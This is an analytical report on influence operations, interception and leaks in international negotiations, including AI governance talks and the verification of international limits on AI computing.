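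There is less evidence that the groups changed any decision. In 2022 nearly 1,000 organisations, including 20 Chinese NGOs with UN status, signed an open letter urging Michelle Bachelet, the UN human rights chief, not to publish her findings on Xinjiang. She published them minutes before her term ended. The council later rejected, by two votes, a proposal to debate them. Xi Jinping had telephoned several heads of state beforehand, and his calls seem a more likely explanation than the letter.

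Some of the activity was closer to spying. In March 2024, 15 activists arranged a confidential meeting with Bachelet's successor, Volker Türk, in an office outside the UN grounds. Minutes before Türk was due, four people claiming to represent a "Guangdong Human Rights Association" came to the door and asked about the meeting. They evidently knew the time and place, though ICIJ does not explain how. When asked about the Chinese NGOs in Geneva, the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that China had contributed "constructively" to human rights governance.

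The Chinese government also uses open methods to keep other groups out. A committee of 19 member states reviews applications for consultative status, and any member can delay one by asking even a trivial question. According to ISHR (2025), the Geneva organisation in whose offices the activists met Türk, China has obstructed more applications this way than any other member. The committee's rules allow these delays, so they are hard-nosed diplomacy rather than a covert operation.

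ICIJ found that 53 of the Chinese NGOs with consultative status pledge loyalty to the Communist Party on their websites or in official documents. A diplomat who looked up one of these NGOs would learn whom it answers to, which would not be clear from a short speech from the floor.

In September 2026, Anthropic described a better-concealed operation. It linked an account on its service, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The operator set up a front NGO that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation. The operator also ghost-wrote testimony on Sudan's civil war for two named people to deliver at the Human Rights Council. Neither speech was to mention the UAE, which UN experts had criticised over its conduct in Sudan. The same operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament. Anthropic contradicts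 itself on the outcome, referring in one place to testimony delivered in a live session and saying in another that it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its audience.

The same problem could arise at an expert dialogue, where organisers often judge unfamiliar participants by their institutes. OpenAI found in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that people in Russia used ChatGPT to promote a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. Most of its social media posts got few views, although Telegram channels run by the operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute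 at conferences, but could not determine what they knew.

### Fake accounts around climate conferences

Azerbaijan hosted the UN climate conference COP29 in November 2024. In July, seven of the ten posts with the most engagement under the two main conference hashtags on X criticised Azerbaijan over its conflict with Armenia. In September, all ten came from the conference's official account.

The campaign group Global Witness (2024) attributed the change to an influx of suspicious accounts. It identified 71 accounts, nearly all less than six months old, that used flowers, trees or other nature scenes as their profile or banner pictures. They mostly reposted other accounts' messages, and 70 per cent of their reposts in September came from the conference account or from Azerbaijani officials and parties. The group found another 111 accounts that behaved in the same way but did not use nature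 pictures. X confirmed the suspicions and acted against most of the accounts. Neither X nor Global Witness identified the operator, and the Azerbaijani government did not reply to the group's questions.

Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation at Northwestern University in Qatar, found many more in October. Of roughly 2,800 accounts that posted about the conference in one week, at least 1,800 were bots, according to SEJ's *Army Of Bots Promotes Petrostate Hosting Global Climate Talks*, which summarises the Washington Post's report. The 2,800 accounts sent about 10,800 posts, reposts and replies, an average of fewer than four each. An account that posts so little attracts hardly any attention, so the pattern shows up only when someone analyses the accounts together.

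Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), a coalition of campaign groups, concluded in *Robo-COPs* (2024) that the activity "seemed to work", citing the change between July and September. This is weak evidence, because a conference's official account gets more attention as the event approaches, and nobody knows what the September ranking would have been without the fake accounts. CAAD also noted in *Robo-COP29* that a 58-second video about accessibility at the venue had more than 840,000 views, though only about 50,000 people were attending. If the views came from bots, the figure overstates how many people the campaign reached. The fake accounts probably made criticism harder to find under two hashtags, but no published evidence shows that they changed a delegate's position or the outcome of the talks.

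Two investigations also found fake accounts promoting the UAE's presidency of the conference in 2023, according to Green Queen's *‘Suspicious’ Social Media Accounts Are Promoting Azerbaijan In Face of Criticism*. Jones, who carried out one of them, told the Guardian in June 2023 that there were at least 100 such accounts. The organisers blamed outsiders who wanted to discredit the conference. This is possible, since anyone can create crude accounts that praise a government, and their discovery embarrasses the host. But the simpler explanation, that someone wanted to promote the UAE, is more likely.

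### Stolen and forged documents

Hack-and-leak operations combine espionage with influence. Intruders steal material, and then they or their sponsors publish it when it will do the most damage. In November 2009, about three weeks before the Copenhagen climate conference, somebody published more than 1,000 emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. Saudi Arabia's chief climate negotiator said the emails would have a huge impact on the talks. Later inquiries cleared the scientists of fraud, and the police closed the case in 2012 without finding the thief. The conference produced no binding treaty, but the American and Chinese positions that stood in the way of one long predated the leak.

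Influence operations can also use papers stolen from the negotiation itself. In October 2019 an anonymous user posted on Reddit 451 pages of British government papers about trade talks with the United States. Few people noticed until Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the opposition, presented them to the press two weeks before the general election. The British government later judged it almost certain that Russian actors had tried to interfere in the election by spreading the papers. The papers were genuine, and ministers had to spend part of the campaign denying that the health service was for sale, though Corbyn's party still lost badly.

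The largest consequences followed a hack of Qatar's state news agency on 24 May 2017, three days after Gulf leaders had met Donald Trump in Riyadh. The hackers published invented remarks by Qatar's emir, including friendly words about Iran. Qatar disowned the remarks at once, but media in neighbouring countries kept repeating them. On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic and transport links with Qatar, and the rupture lasted until January 2021. The Washington Post reported that American intelligence officials believed the UAE had arranged the hack, which the UAE denied. The four governments had been quarrelling with Qatar for years, so the forgery was probably more an occasion for cutting ties than the reason.

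AI tools make convincing forgeries easier to produce. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had used original design files to forge communications from the country's defence ministry and police. An Iranian state-aligned group attributed false claims to the American policy institutes CSIS, Brookings and RAND during the 2026 war. Delegates often read papers from such institutes on the way to a meeting, and few would call the author to check them. Forgers can also hide an invented page among genuine stolen ones, as Keir Giles fears someone will do with his stolen mail.

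### Operations aimed at AI policy

The best-documented covert campaigns on AI policy concern data centre construction in the United States. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China.

The people behind the first operation probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They had ChatGPT write short comments and draw comic strips in English that blamed data centres for higher household electricity bills. They posted these on X from accounts that posed as ordinary Americans, alongside links to genuine news stories about the electricity market. They also asked ChatGPT to polish a work report that explained how to build believable Facebook characters out of everyday posts and keep backup accounts in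 case Facebook closed some.

The second group produced cartoons about American tariffs and technology policy, with instructions to show Trump and leave out Xi. OpenAI connected it to a set of X accounts that had falsely claimed since late 2025 that their ChatGPT data had been stolen. Most of the two campaigns' posts got little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest grade. It did not publish the total number of accounts. OpenAI's modest estimate of the effect is more believable because the company had some reason to exaggerate the threat, as it was one of the targets and wants data centres built.

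In August, X disclosed that its safety team had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, according to *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026). About 200 of them had posted on AI and energy in ways that X thought could manipulate the debate. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has an AI business that depends on data centres.

The 200 accounts joined a debate in which most Americans already had an opinion. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61 per cent of respondents opposed new data centres in their area, 12 points more than in February and March. Foreign accounts may have contributed to the increase, but nobody has measured their effect, and higher electricity bills and local disputes are more obvious causes.

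The two campaigns OpenAI described did not target a summit or a text under negotiation. They could still affect negotiations, because American negotiators cannot easily make promises about data centres that voters at home will not accept. None of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report concerned AI policy.

The AI companies have also found that producing more content does not bring more readers. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites, and Anthropic found that most of those it could identify drew little engagement. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that posts from the same AI-generated batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, and concluded that other factors mattered more than the use of AI. As of that month, Google had not seen any group running such operations gain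 capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. Operations reached the most real people when a state broadcaster or radio station carried their material.

### Accusations against genuine critics

Critics object that alarm about foreign influence gives the powerful an easy way to dismiss opponents. In May 2026, hundreds of people in Box Elder County, Utah, protested against a planned 40,000-acre data centre. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the project's lead investor, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. He later admitted he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*).

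Richards also criticises an analysis by Alethea, a Washington company that tracks online threats. The New York Times based a widely noticed article on the analysis in July. Alethea had documented posts about data centres by Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media and by covert accounts. Richards does not dispute that the posts are real, but argues that nearly all of them repeat or translate accurate work by American journalists and researchers. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact and that to suggest otherwise "would be dishonest", though it had also warned of stalled permits and radicalised opposition.

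The objection is largely right about data centres. In June the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns. Its letter cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. That estimate covers all opposition, most of it presumably local, so it cannot show how much foreign accounts contributed. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected Republicans and supporters of AI to use OpenAI's findings to support claims of foreign meddling.

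However, a covert operation can do harm even when its content is accurate. A reader may see a true story about electricity prices, posted by an apparent neighbour who is really a contractor in China, and take it as a sign of local feeling. The operation misleads readers about who is speaking and how many people agree. Investigators can expose this by showing who controls an account, but that is not evidence about real residents who share its opinion. O'Leary instead inferred a sponsor from the protesters' opinion.

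At the UN, governments accuse their critics in the same way. Chinese diplomats have asked the human rights office to refuse entry to Tibetans and Uyghurs, whom they call "secessionists". The office told ICIJ that it could not separate "authentic" NGOs from others, because the distinction was unworkable and open to abuse. Government-organised groups therefore keep their speaking slots, but governments could also use a power to exclude such groups against their critics. The UN already asks applicants whether officials sit on their boards and how much of their money comes from governments. Showing those answers beside each speaker's name would inform delegates of the group's government ties without excluding anyone.

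## How interception and leaks change a negotiation

Suppose that state A and state B are negotiating how many inspections B's experts may make at A's data centres each year. A would accept at most 12, and B needs at least 4 to believe what A tells it. These limits are their reservation points, and neither state knows the other's. Both would prefer any number from 4 to 12 to no agreement. They haggle and settle at 8, four inspections better than each state's limit.

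Now suppose B's intelligence service reads the instructions A's foreign ministry sent its delegation. B learns that A will accept up to 12, so it lowers its demand to 11 and stops there. A's negotiators protest, but 11 still beats no agreement, and they sign. The deal is seven inspections better than B's limit but only one better than A's. B probably can't get 12, because A gains nothing by signing at its limit, and a minister who feels cornered may refuse.

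The two states' combined gain is still eight inspections, so here the interception changed only who gained. Interception can also affect whether the two sides reach an agreement at all, and this effect sometimes helps both of them.

### How bluffing kills agreements

A state that doesn't know the other side's limit has a reason to exaggerate its own. In 1983 the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how much exaggeration is in each side's interest under a simple rule. Side A secretly writes down an offer, and side B secretly writes down a demand. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, they settle halfway between the two. Otherwise they make no deal.

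Suppose each state's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 16, and both states know this. If each expects the other to exaggerate sensibly, A does best to offer two-thirds of its limit plus 1⅓, and B does best to demand two-thirds of its limit plus 4. With limits of 12 and 4, A offers 9⅓, B demands 6⅔, and they settle at 8.

With limits of 9 and 7, however, A offers 7⅓ and B demands 8⅔, so the talks fail, although 8 would have suited both. Under these assumptions, talks fail whenever the limits are less than 4 apart, which prevents about 44 per cent of the possible agreements. These agreements would have brought the smallest gains, so the two states lose only about 16 per cent of the total benefit. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the same year that no other negotiating procedure can remove such losses altogether unless an outsider pays the two sides to agree.

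The table shows how the result depends on who knows what. Each state's gain is the number of inspections by which the result beats its limit.

| A accepts at most | B needs at least | Who knows the other's limit | Probable result | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | Neither | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | Only B | About 11 | 1 | 7 |
| 12 | 4 | Only A | About 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | Both | About 8 | 4 | 4 |
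| 9 | 7 | Neither | No agreement | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | Both | 8 | 1 | 1 |

When both states know the limits are 9 and 7, neither gains by bluffing. Even if only B knows them, it can hold out for a number that A can accept, so the two still reach an agreement, but on terms that favour B.

Knowing A's instructions doesn't always help B, though. If A's limit is 3 and B needs 4, B may read the instructions, decide the talks are hopeless and leave, when another month of persuasion might have moved A's government to 5. A may also discover the interception and break off the talks. Or it may send its delegation false instructions giving a limit of 6, and B, which needs only 4, may settle for 5 and think it has done well.

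### Japan's telegrams in Washington

In November 1921 the United States brought the main naval powers to Washington to limit their fleets. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap dozens of big warships and keep the rest in the ratio 5:5:3. The Japanese delegation wanted 5:5:3.5, or 70 per cent of American strength instead of 60. The final treaty allowed the Americans 525,000 tons of battleships, so the disputed 10 per cent came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. According to *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* (Ferris, 2016), officers in both navies thought this difference might decide whether Japan could fend off the American fleet in a war.

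Tokyo sent its instructions by telegraph, and Herbert Yardley read them. Yardley, a former railway telegraph operator, ran a small codebreaking office in New York, which the State and War Departments secretly paid for. Telegraph companies supplied copies of the messages. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, an NSA history article, describes telegram number 700, which Tokyo sent on 28 November and Yardley's staff decoded on 2 December. The Japanese government told its delegates to "avoid any clash" with Britain and America. It also gave them an order of retreat from the 10:7 they had asked for:

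1. Offer 10:6.5.
2. Accept 10:6, if Japan could keep its new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers would reduce or freeze their fortifications in the Pacific.
3. Accept Hughes's original 10:6 proposal only if there was no way to avoid it.

Hughes did not move on the ratio. Around 10 December Tokyo dropped its demand for 10:7, and by 15 December the three powers had settled on 10:6. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and got a freeze on fortifications that covered the Philippines and Guam. This was Japan's second fallback position, and an opponent who had not read the telegram might have settled for the first.

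The decoded telegrams also showed Hughes how much Japan cared about the American bases. Congress was unlikely to pay for stronger ones, so he could agree not to strengthen them and give up little. Yardley's office also helped in talks about Yap, a Pacific island where important undersea telegraph cables met. Nedved (2023) explains that the Americans learned Japan would give them the cable rights they wanted if they respected its mandate to govern the island. In both cases, the Americans learned of a condition they could easily meet.

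American official histories give Yardley a lot of credit. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* says Hughes only had to keep pressing until the Japanese agreed, but admits that the story "may be only 80 percent true". In a 2019 history note, the NSA writes that the United States "out-negotiated" Japan thanks to Yardley's work. Ferris thinks the 5:5:3 ratio might have emerged anyway, because Britain and the United States both wanted it and had strong bargaining positions, and the *New York Times* had guessed how far Japan would go.

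Admiral Kato, the head of the Japanese delegation, had almost revealed the limit himself in mid-November, when he told the press that Japan should have a proportion "slightly greater than 60 percent". Hughes quoted this remark to his ambassador in Tokyo about two weeks before Yardley's staff decoded number 700, in a telegram reproduced in the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. The ambassador reported from ordinary conversations that the Japanese government strongly wanted an agreement. Yardley probably gave Hughes the confidence to hold his position, which is valuable to a negotiator but less than the legend suggests.

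Japan also did better than the ratio implies. Ferris points out that it would have fallen much further behind in a building race, and that it scrapped far fewer ships than Britain or the United States. The American and British navies privately agreed that the treaty left Britain notably stronger at sea than the United States. American codebreakers had read almost nothing important from the British delegation.

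Britain had the better codebreakers. They could read the main American and Japanese codes, but they could not tap the cables that carried the key telegrams between Tokyo and Washington. American policymakers were at home and had little reason to telegraph their plans abroad. Ferris calls this a powerful argument for holding conferences in one's own capital.

### Leaks from climate and telecommunications talks

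Interception usually stays secret, and only the state that did it benefits. A leak reaches the other delegations, the press and the voters at once, and it can change the limits of what a government will accept. If a newspaper in state A reports that the government would accept 12 inspections, the opposition will ask why it would accept any, and the minister may no longer dare to sign even 8. Most leaks expose a draft instead of a limit. A draft may show what one side hopes to get without showing what it would give in return, so readers often mistake it for the whole bargain.

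The best-known example comes from the Copenhagen climate conference. On 8 December 2009, the second day, the *Guardian* published a draft agreement that the Danish hosts had shown only to a selected group of governments. Many developing countries objected that the Danes had written it without them and that it seemed to set aside the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that bound only rich countries to cut their emissions. Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who spoke for more than 130 developing countries, attacked the draft but said those countries would not walk out.

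The Danes never formally tabled the draft. On the last night a small group of leaders wrote a short accord, and the full conference only "took note" of it because several countries refused to adopt it. The leak probably made it harder for the hosts to pose as neutral, but the selective consultation would have caused resentment whenever it became known. News agencies had a copy of the draft before the conference opened, and American spies knew of the Danish plan too, so the leak mainly informed the poorer delegations and the public.

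In 2012 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, was preparing to revise its telecommunications treaty at a conference in Dubai. Governments and paying corporate members could read the proposals, but the public could not. That June, Jerry Brito and Eli Dourado, two researchers at George Mason University, set up a website called WCITLeaks, after the conference's initials, and invited anyone who had the documents to upload them anonymously. They soon had the main draft, and in July the ITU's governing council decided to publish it officially.

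During the conference in December, the site published a proposal by Russia, China and several Arab states that would have strengthened governments' control over internet names and addresses. Its sponsors withdrew it two days later, though it might have failed anyway, because the Americans had already said they would reject anything of the kind. Of the 144 delegations with voting rights, 89 signed the treaty, and the United States and most European countries did not. The leaks helped opponents organise, which suited the site's founders, who did not want the ITU to have a larger role in running the internet.

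### Leaked AI drafts

Texts on AI governance leak as well. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, obtained the draft statement for the February 2025 Paris AI summit from several people and published the full text, dated 30 January, the week before the summit. In Transformer's *Leaked*, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI calls the draft a "wasted opportunity" because it barely mentions the risks of advanced AI. Herbie Bradley, who used to work at the UK AI Safety Institute, predicted that the new American administration would not want to sign and thought Britain should then consider refusing too.

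By 4 February, Hersey (2025) had seen other drafts with weaker ambitions on human rights, jobs and the environment, as reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*. Hürriyet Daily News' *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit* cited media reports before the leaders' session suggesting that neither Britain nor the United States would sign the statement as it stood. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries and regional blocs signed, but Britain and the United States did not.

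The criticism hardly changed the text. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) went to member states on 7 February, marked restricted, with what the covering note called "a minor update in the title". The opening of the final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), repeats the leaked draft almost word for word. Organisers who have already consulted dozens of governments can't easily reopen a text a few days before a summit. CSIS says agreement was also harder to reach because more than 100 countries took part, compared with about 30 at Bletchley Park. There is no evidence that the leak caused either refusal, but it gave the public several days' warning of both.

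A leaked bill in the United States had a faster effect. On Friday 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and that it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive by the following Tuesday. The same day, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite part of the draft. Anthropic admitted that a clause overriding some state laws was "not precise enough".

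Anthropic could change its draft quickly because it did not need other governments to agree. Its lobbying of Congress is not an international negotiation, but the leak still affected its bargaining position. Legislators who want stricter rules now know what the company hoped to get and can treat the published draft as the minimum it must accept. If Anthropic had planned to trade concessions later, it probably can no longer get anything in return for some of them.

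### Closed doors and open ones

In January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". A year later he negotiated much of the Treaty of Versailles in private with the leaders of Britain, France and Italy.

Political scientists have found good reasons to negotiate in private. Jon Elster compared two assemblies that wrote constitutions at about the same time. The Philadelphia convention of 1787 met in secret, and its delegates could bargain and change their minds. The French assembly of 1789–91 debated in front of noisy public galleries, which encouraged speakers to play to the crowd. David Stasavage models the problem formally in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004). Voters can't be sure whose interests a negotiator is serving, so a negotiator they are watching has a reason to prove loyalty by taking a hard line, even when a compromise would serve the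 voters better.

Secrecy also has a drawback in the same model, because it keeps voters from noticing a negotiator who is serving somebody else. Elster, too, saw some good in publicity. People who defend a demand in public must look for reasons that others could accept, and they may later feel bound by those reasons, even if they didn't believe them at first.

Openness also has practical advantages. Governments negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement largely in secret from 2008, while drafts kept leaking. Many Europeans objected to the secrecy as well as the contents, and in July 2012 the European Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39. The negotiators had agreed on terms that all their governments could sign, but had not prepared the people who had to approve them. In the ITU's case, confidentiality excluded the public but not the companies with a commercial interest.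 The same could easily happen in AI talks, because governments depend on the laboratories for technical advice and may show them drafts that nobody else outside government sees.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different documents. In 2015 the European Commission began to publish its proposed texts for a trade agreement with the United States, but kept its tariff offers and the joint drafts confidential. Outsiders could check the proposals for mistakes, and the Americans still had to guess how much the Commission would concede. AI negotiators could also publish their proposed rules and keep their reservation points secret. This would not stop leaks of the joint draft, but a leaked compromise is less of a shock when people have already read each side's opening proposals.

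### What caution costs

Delegations that expect eavesdroppers change how they work, whether or not anyone is listening. One response is to settle the policy at home and send nothing sensitive afterwards. Hughes did this in 1921, fixing the American position before the conference and keeping it to himself, while the British and Japanese had to work out their replies by telegram. Ferris suggests that a host who wants to read other delegations' messages should therefore surprise them, so that they have to consult their capitals.

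A prepared script helps little when talks take an unexpected turn, though. Delegates who can't safely consult their capital have to refuse new ideas or postpone them. Vaguer instructions have a similar drawback. If A tells its negotiator only to keep the number of inspections low, B can't learn A's limit by reading the message, but the negotiator doesn't know it either. If offered 11, the negotiator may reject a deal their government would have accepted, or call home to ask.

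A smaller delegation has fewer phones to infect and fewer people who might leak, but it also leaves out people whose support the government will need later. At the London Naval Conference of 1930, the civilian members of the Japanese delegation spent a month negotiating a compromise with the British and Americans and hid it from the delegation's naval officers. The two groups reported to Tokyo in separate codes. When the officers found out in March, the navy started a press campaign against the deal in Japan, and the cabinet accepted it only after weeks of crisis. An AI delegation that left out its military or export-control officials to keep a secret could face the same kind of opposition at home.

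Some governments go further and keep their experts at home. The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to Timsina (2025), the authorities feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about Chinese progress, or that the Americans would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. GZERO Media (2025) describes a series of warnings by officials in several technology hubs, not a formal ban. The Standard (2025) adds that a start-up founder had cancelled a trip the year before on Beijing's instructions. All three accounts depend on the *Journal*'s unnamed sources.

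Since then the restrictions have become tighter and more official:

- By the summer of 2026 the government had reportedly stopped senior AI engineers from going abroad because it feared that Western companies would poach them (*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026)).
- On 15 September new rules took effect that allow exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).
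- At the end of September the Slovenian magazine Monitor reported that founders, leading researchers and managers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba needed permission from Beijing even for short private trips, and that the lists now included their spouses and children (Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026)).

Travel restrictions on AI experts harm expert dialogues whether they are meant to protect companies against poaching or to protect negotiations. The people who understand the newest Chinese models best may be unable to attend a meeting in Geneva. Those who get permission have a reason to avoid saying anything that could endanger their next trip, and foreign participants may wonder what their Chinese counterparts will have to report when they return. The organisers can move the meeting to China, which gives the Chinese government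 the advantages of hosting, or hold it by video, where anyone can secretly record it.

### What the talks themselves reveal

Some former officials think governments lose more by staying away from talks than they protect. Jeannette Chu, the senior export-control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued this at an Asia Society event in July 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her as saying that Americans "get visibility into where China is going" with AI by talking to Chinese officials. She also asked whether the United States wanted to give up the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

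Her argument is persuasive as far as it goes. An official who spends two days with counterparts learns which questions worry them and which subjects they avoid, without breaking into anything. But an official in Beijing could read her remarks as a reason to keep Chinese experts at home. Both governments can be right to see the talks as a source of intelligence, and each will still find them worthwhile if it learns more than it gives away or gains something else, such as a way to report an accident. Open exchange also has an advantage over interception because each side chooses what it reveals.

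Spying can calm a negotiation. Britain hosted the London conference of 1930, and its codebreakers read telegrams to and from every delegation. Japan again wanted 70 per cent of American strength, this time in cruisers and other lighter warships, and the first two months produced little. The British learned from the telegrams that Japanese politicians wanted a settlement and would persuade their admirals to accept it, and that Japanese and American delegates were mostly telling them the truth in person. The British could therefore be patient, and had more reason to trust an agreement with both delegations.

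Robert Craigie, the chief British negotiator, used the telegrams to find a compromise. The Americans could build 18 heavy cruisers to Japan's 12, but would delay starting the last three until the treaty was about to expire. On paper Japan would have two-thirds of the American strength, but while the treaty lasted it would have nearly the 70 per cent it wanted. Craigie suggested the idea to the Japanese privately and could then read how they reported it to Tokyo. Ferris thinks Craigie might have managed without the codebreakers, since the solution was fairly obvious, but with much more difficulty. He describes their work as "a tool, a balm, and an insurance policy" for the negotiators.

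The same intercepts also frightened the British unnecessarily. A French diplomat in Tokyo was encouraging Japan to take positions that could have wrecked the conference, and in London this looked like a French plot. But he was acting without his government's authority, and the Japanese foreign minister had little respect for him. Then, worried by the Japanese navy's resistance, the British and American governments pressed Tokyo to decide. This annoyed the Japanese politicians who were already on their side, and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, apologised to the head of the Japanese delegation.

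The reassurance also depended on the Japanese not knowing that anyone was reading their telegrams. A government that suspects an eavesdropper can write its messages for that reader, so a careful eavesdropper will trust them less. In the AI talks between the United States and China, each government has good reason to assume the other is listening.

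## Verification talks and the information they expose

Negotiators can't design checks on data centres without telling each other about those data centres, though they can sign an agreement without revealing the worst terms they would accept. If two states want to limit how much computing either may use to train an AI model, their experts also have to discuss how an operator might cheat. A spy who gets into the talks hears what both sides say.

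### What inspectors need to know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes four ways a government could break a limit on AI. It could misreport a computing job, accurately report a job that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices, run an unreported job in a data centre that inspectors know about, or run one in a secret data centre. Ruling out only three of these achieves little, because a cheating government will use the fourth.

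Baker and colleagues therefore want anyone with thousands of high-end AI chips to declare both the chips and what they do. Checking such declarations takes several kinds of information:

| What inspectors need | What they can check with it | What an opponent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and locations of chips | Whether any chips are missing from the count | Estimate the state's AI capacity and choose sites to sabotage or attack |
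| Network layouts | Whether a monitoring device on the cables sees everything that goes in and out | Plan an intrusion |
| Power use | Whether the chips worked harder than the reported jobs required | Learn how much capacity is idle and what the site's electricity supply depends on |
| Types of computing job | Whether the operator is training a new model or serving customers | Follow the timing and direction of a rival's research |
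| Security gaps | Whether the operator could fake the evidence | Attack similar equipment elsewhere |

Declarations of use would be the most sensitive, since they would include a model's weights, training data and code. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That comparison is fair for theft but weaker for sabotage, because engineers build missile silos to survive an attack, while a data centre depends on exposed cooling equipment and power lines.

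A full declaration would add a lot to the public record. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a catalogue of large AI data centres that the research group Epoch AI compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images. The catalogued sites hold only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million chips, but an owner may spread its chips over dozens of sites. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

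Security gaps are awkward to discuss even between friendly governments. Some verification plans rely on chips to keep an accurate record of their own work, so experts have to ask how an operator could defeat the chips' protections. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in protections of this kind from Intel and its competitor AMD. A government that raised a new flaw in the talks might have the same flaw in its own data centres.

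### When monitoring shows too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because monitoring strong enough to catch cheating may also show the other side what to attack. If no level of monitoring satisfies both states, they will make no deal, even though both would be better off with one.

In their model, state B could secretly build up its forces. State A could respond by building up too, or by attacking. Either would cost both states a lot, so a deal saves them money and risk, and A can offer B part of the saving as a reward for keeping to it. B can stay closed, which leaves A to rely on satellites and spies, or it can let inspectors in. In simplified notation:

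- *p* is the chance that A detects an attempt to cheat in a given period;
- *s* is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period;
- *G* is how much better off B would be after succeeding than if the deal had collapsed;
- *k* is what the attempt costs B;
- *R* is the reward that B loses if the deal collapses.

Leaving out the discount that both states apply to future gains, B will comply if

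*R* × [*s* + *p*(1 − *s*)] ≥ *s* × *G* − *k*.

The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating. The bracketed term on the left is the chance that B loses its reward, either because it succeeds and everybody can see the new weapons, or because it fails and A catches it. Suppose *s* is 0.2, *G* is 40, *k* is 1 and *R* is 10. B's expected gain is then 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7, and the inequality holds only if *p* is at least 0.625. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

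There is also a maximum level of openness, called the security requirement. The more A's inspectors see, the better A would do in a conflict. Above the maximum, A would rather use what it has learned than keep to the deal, and B knows this. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that state B's secret is a forbidden training run in a data centre. Satellites alone might give A a *p* of 0.2. Letting inspectors count chips and read a power meter at the fence might raise *p* to 0.5. Letting them also walk through the halls and monitor the network might raise it to 0.7, but they would then learn about the cooling system, the power supply and the locks. A needs a *p* of 0.625, so if B can't safely allow inspections that raise it above 0.5, the two states will make no deal.

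The states can make a deal possible by lowering the minimum *p* that A needs. If the agreement let B keep training models up to a certain size, a secret larger run would give B a smaller advantage. With a *G* of 30 instead of 40, A would need a *p* of only 0.375, and counting chips and reading the meter would be enough. The states can also raise the maximum by using methods that detect as much cheating but reveal less of everything else. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is why engineers put so much effort into hiding what inspectors don't need to see.

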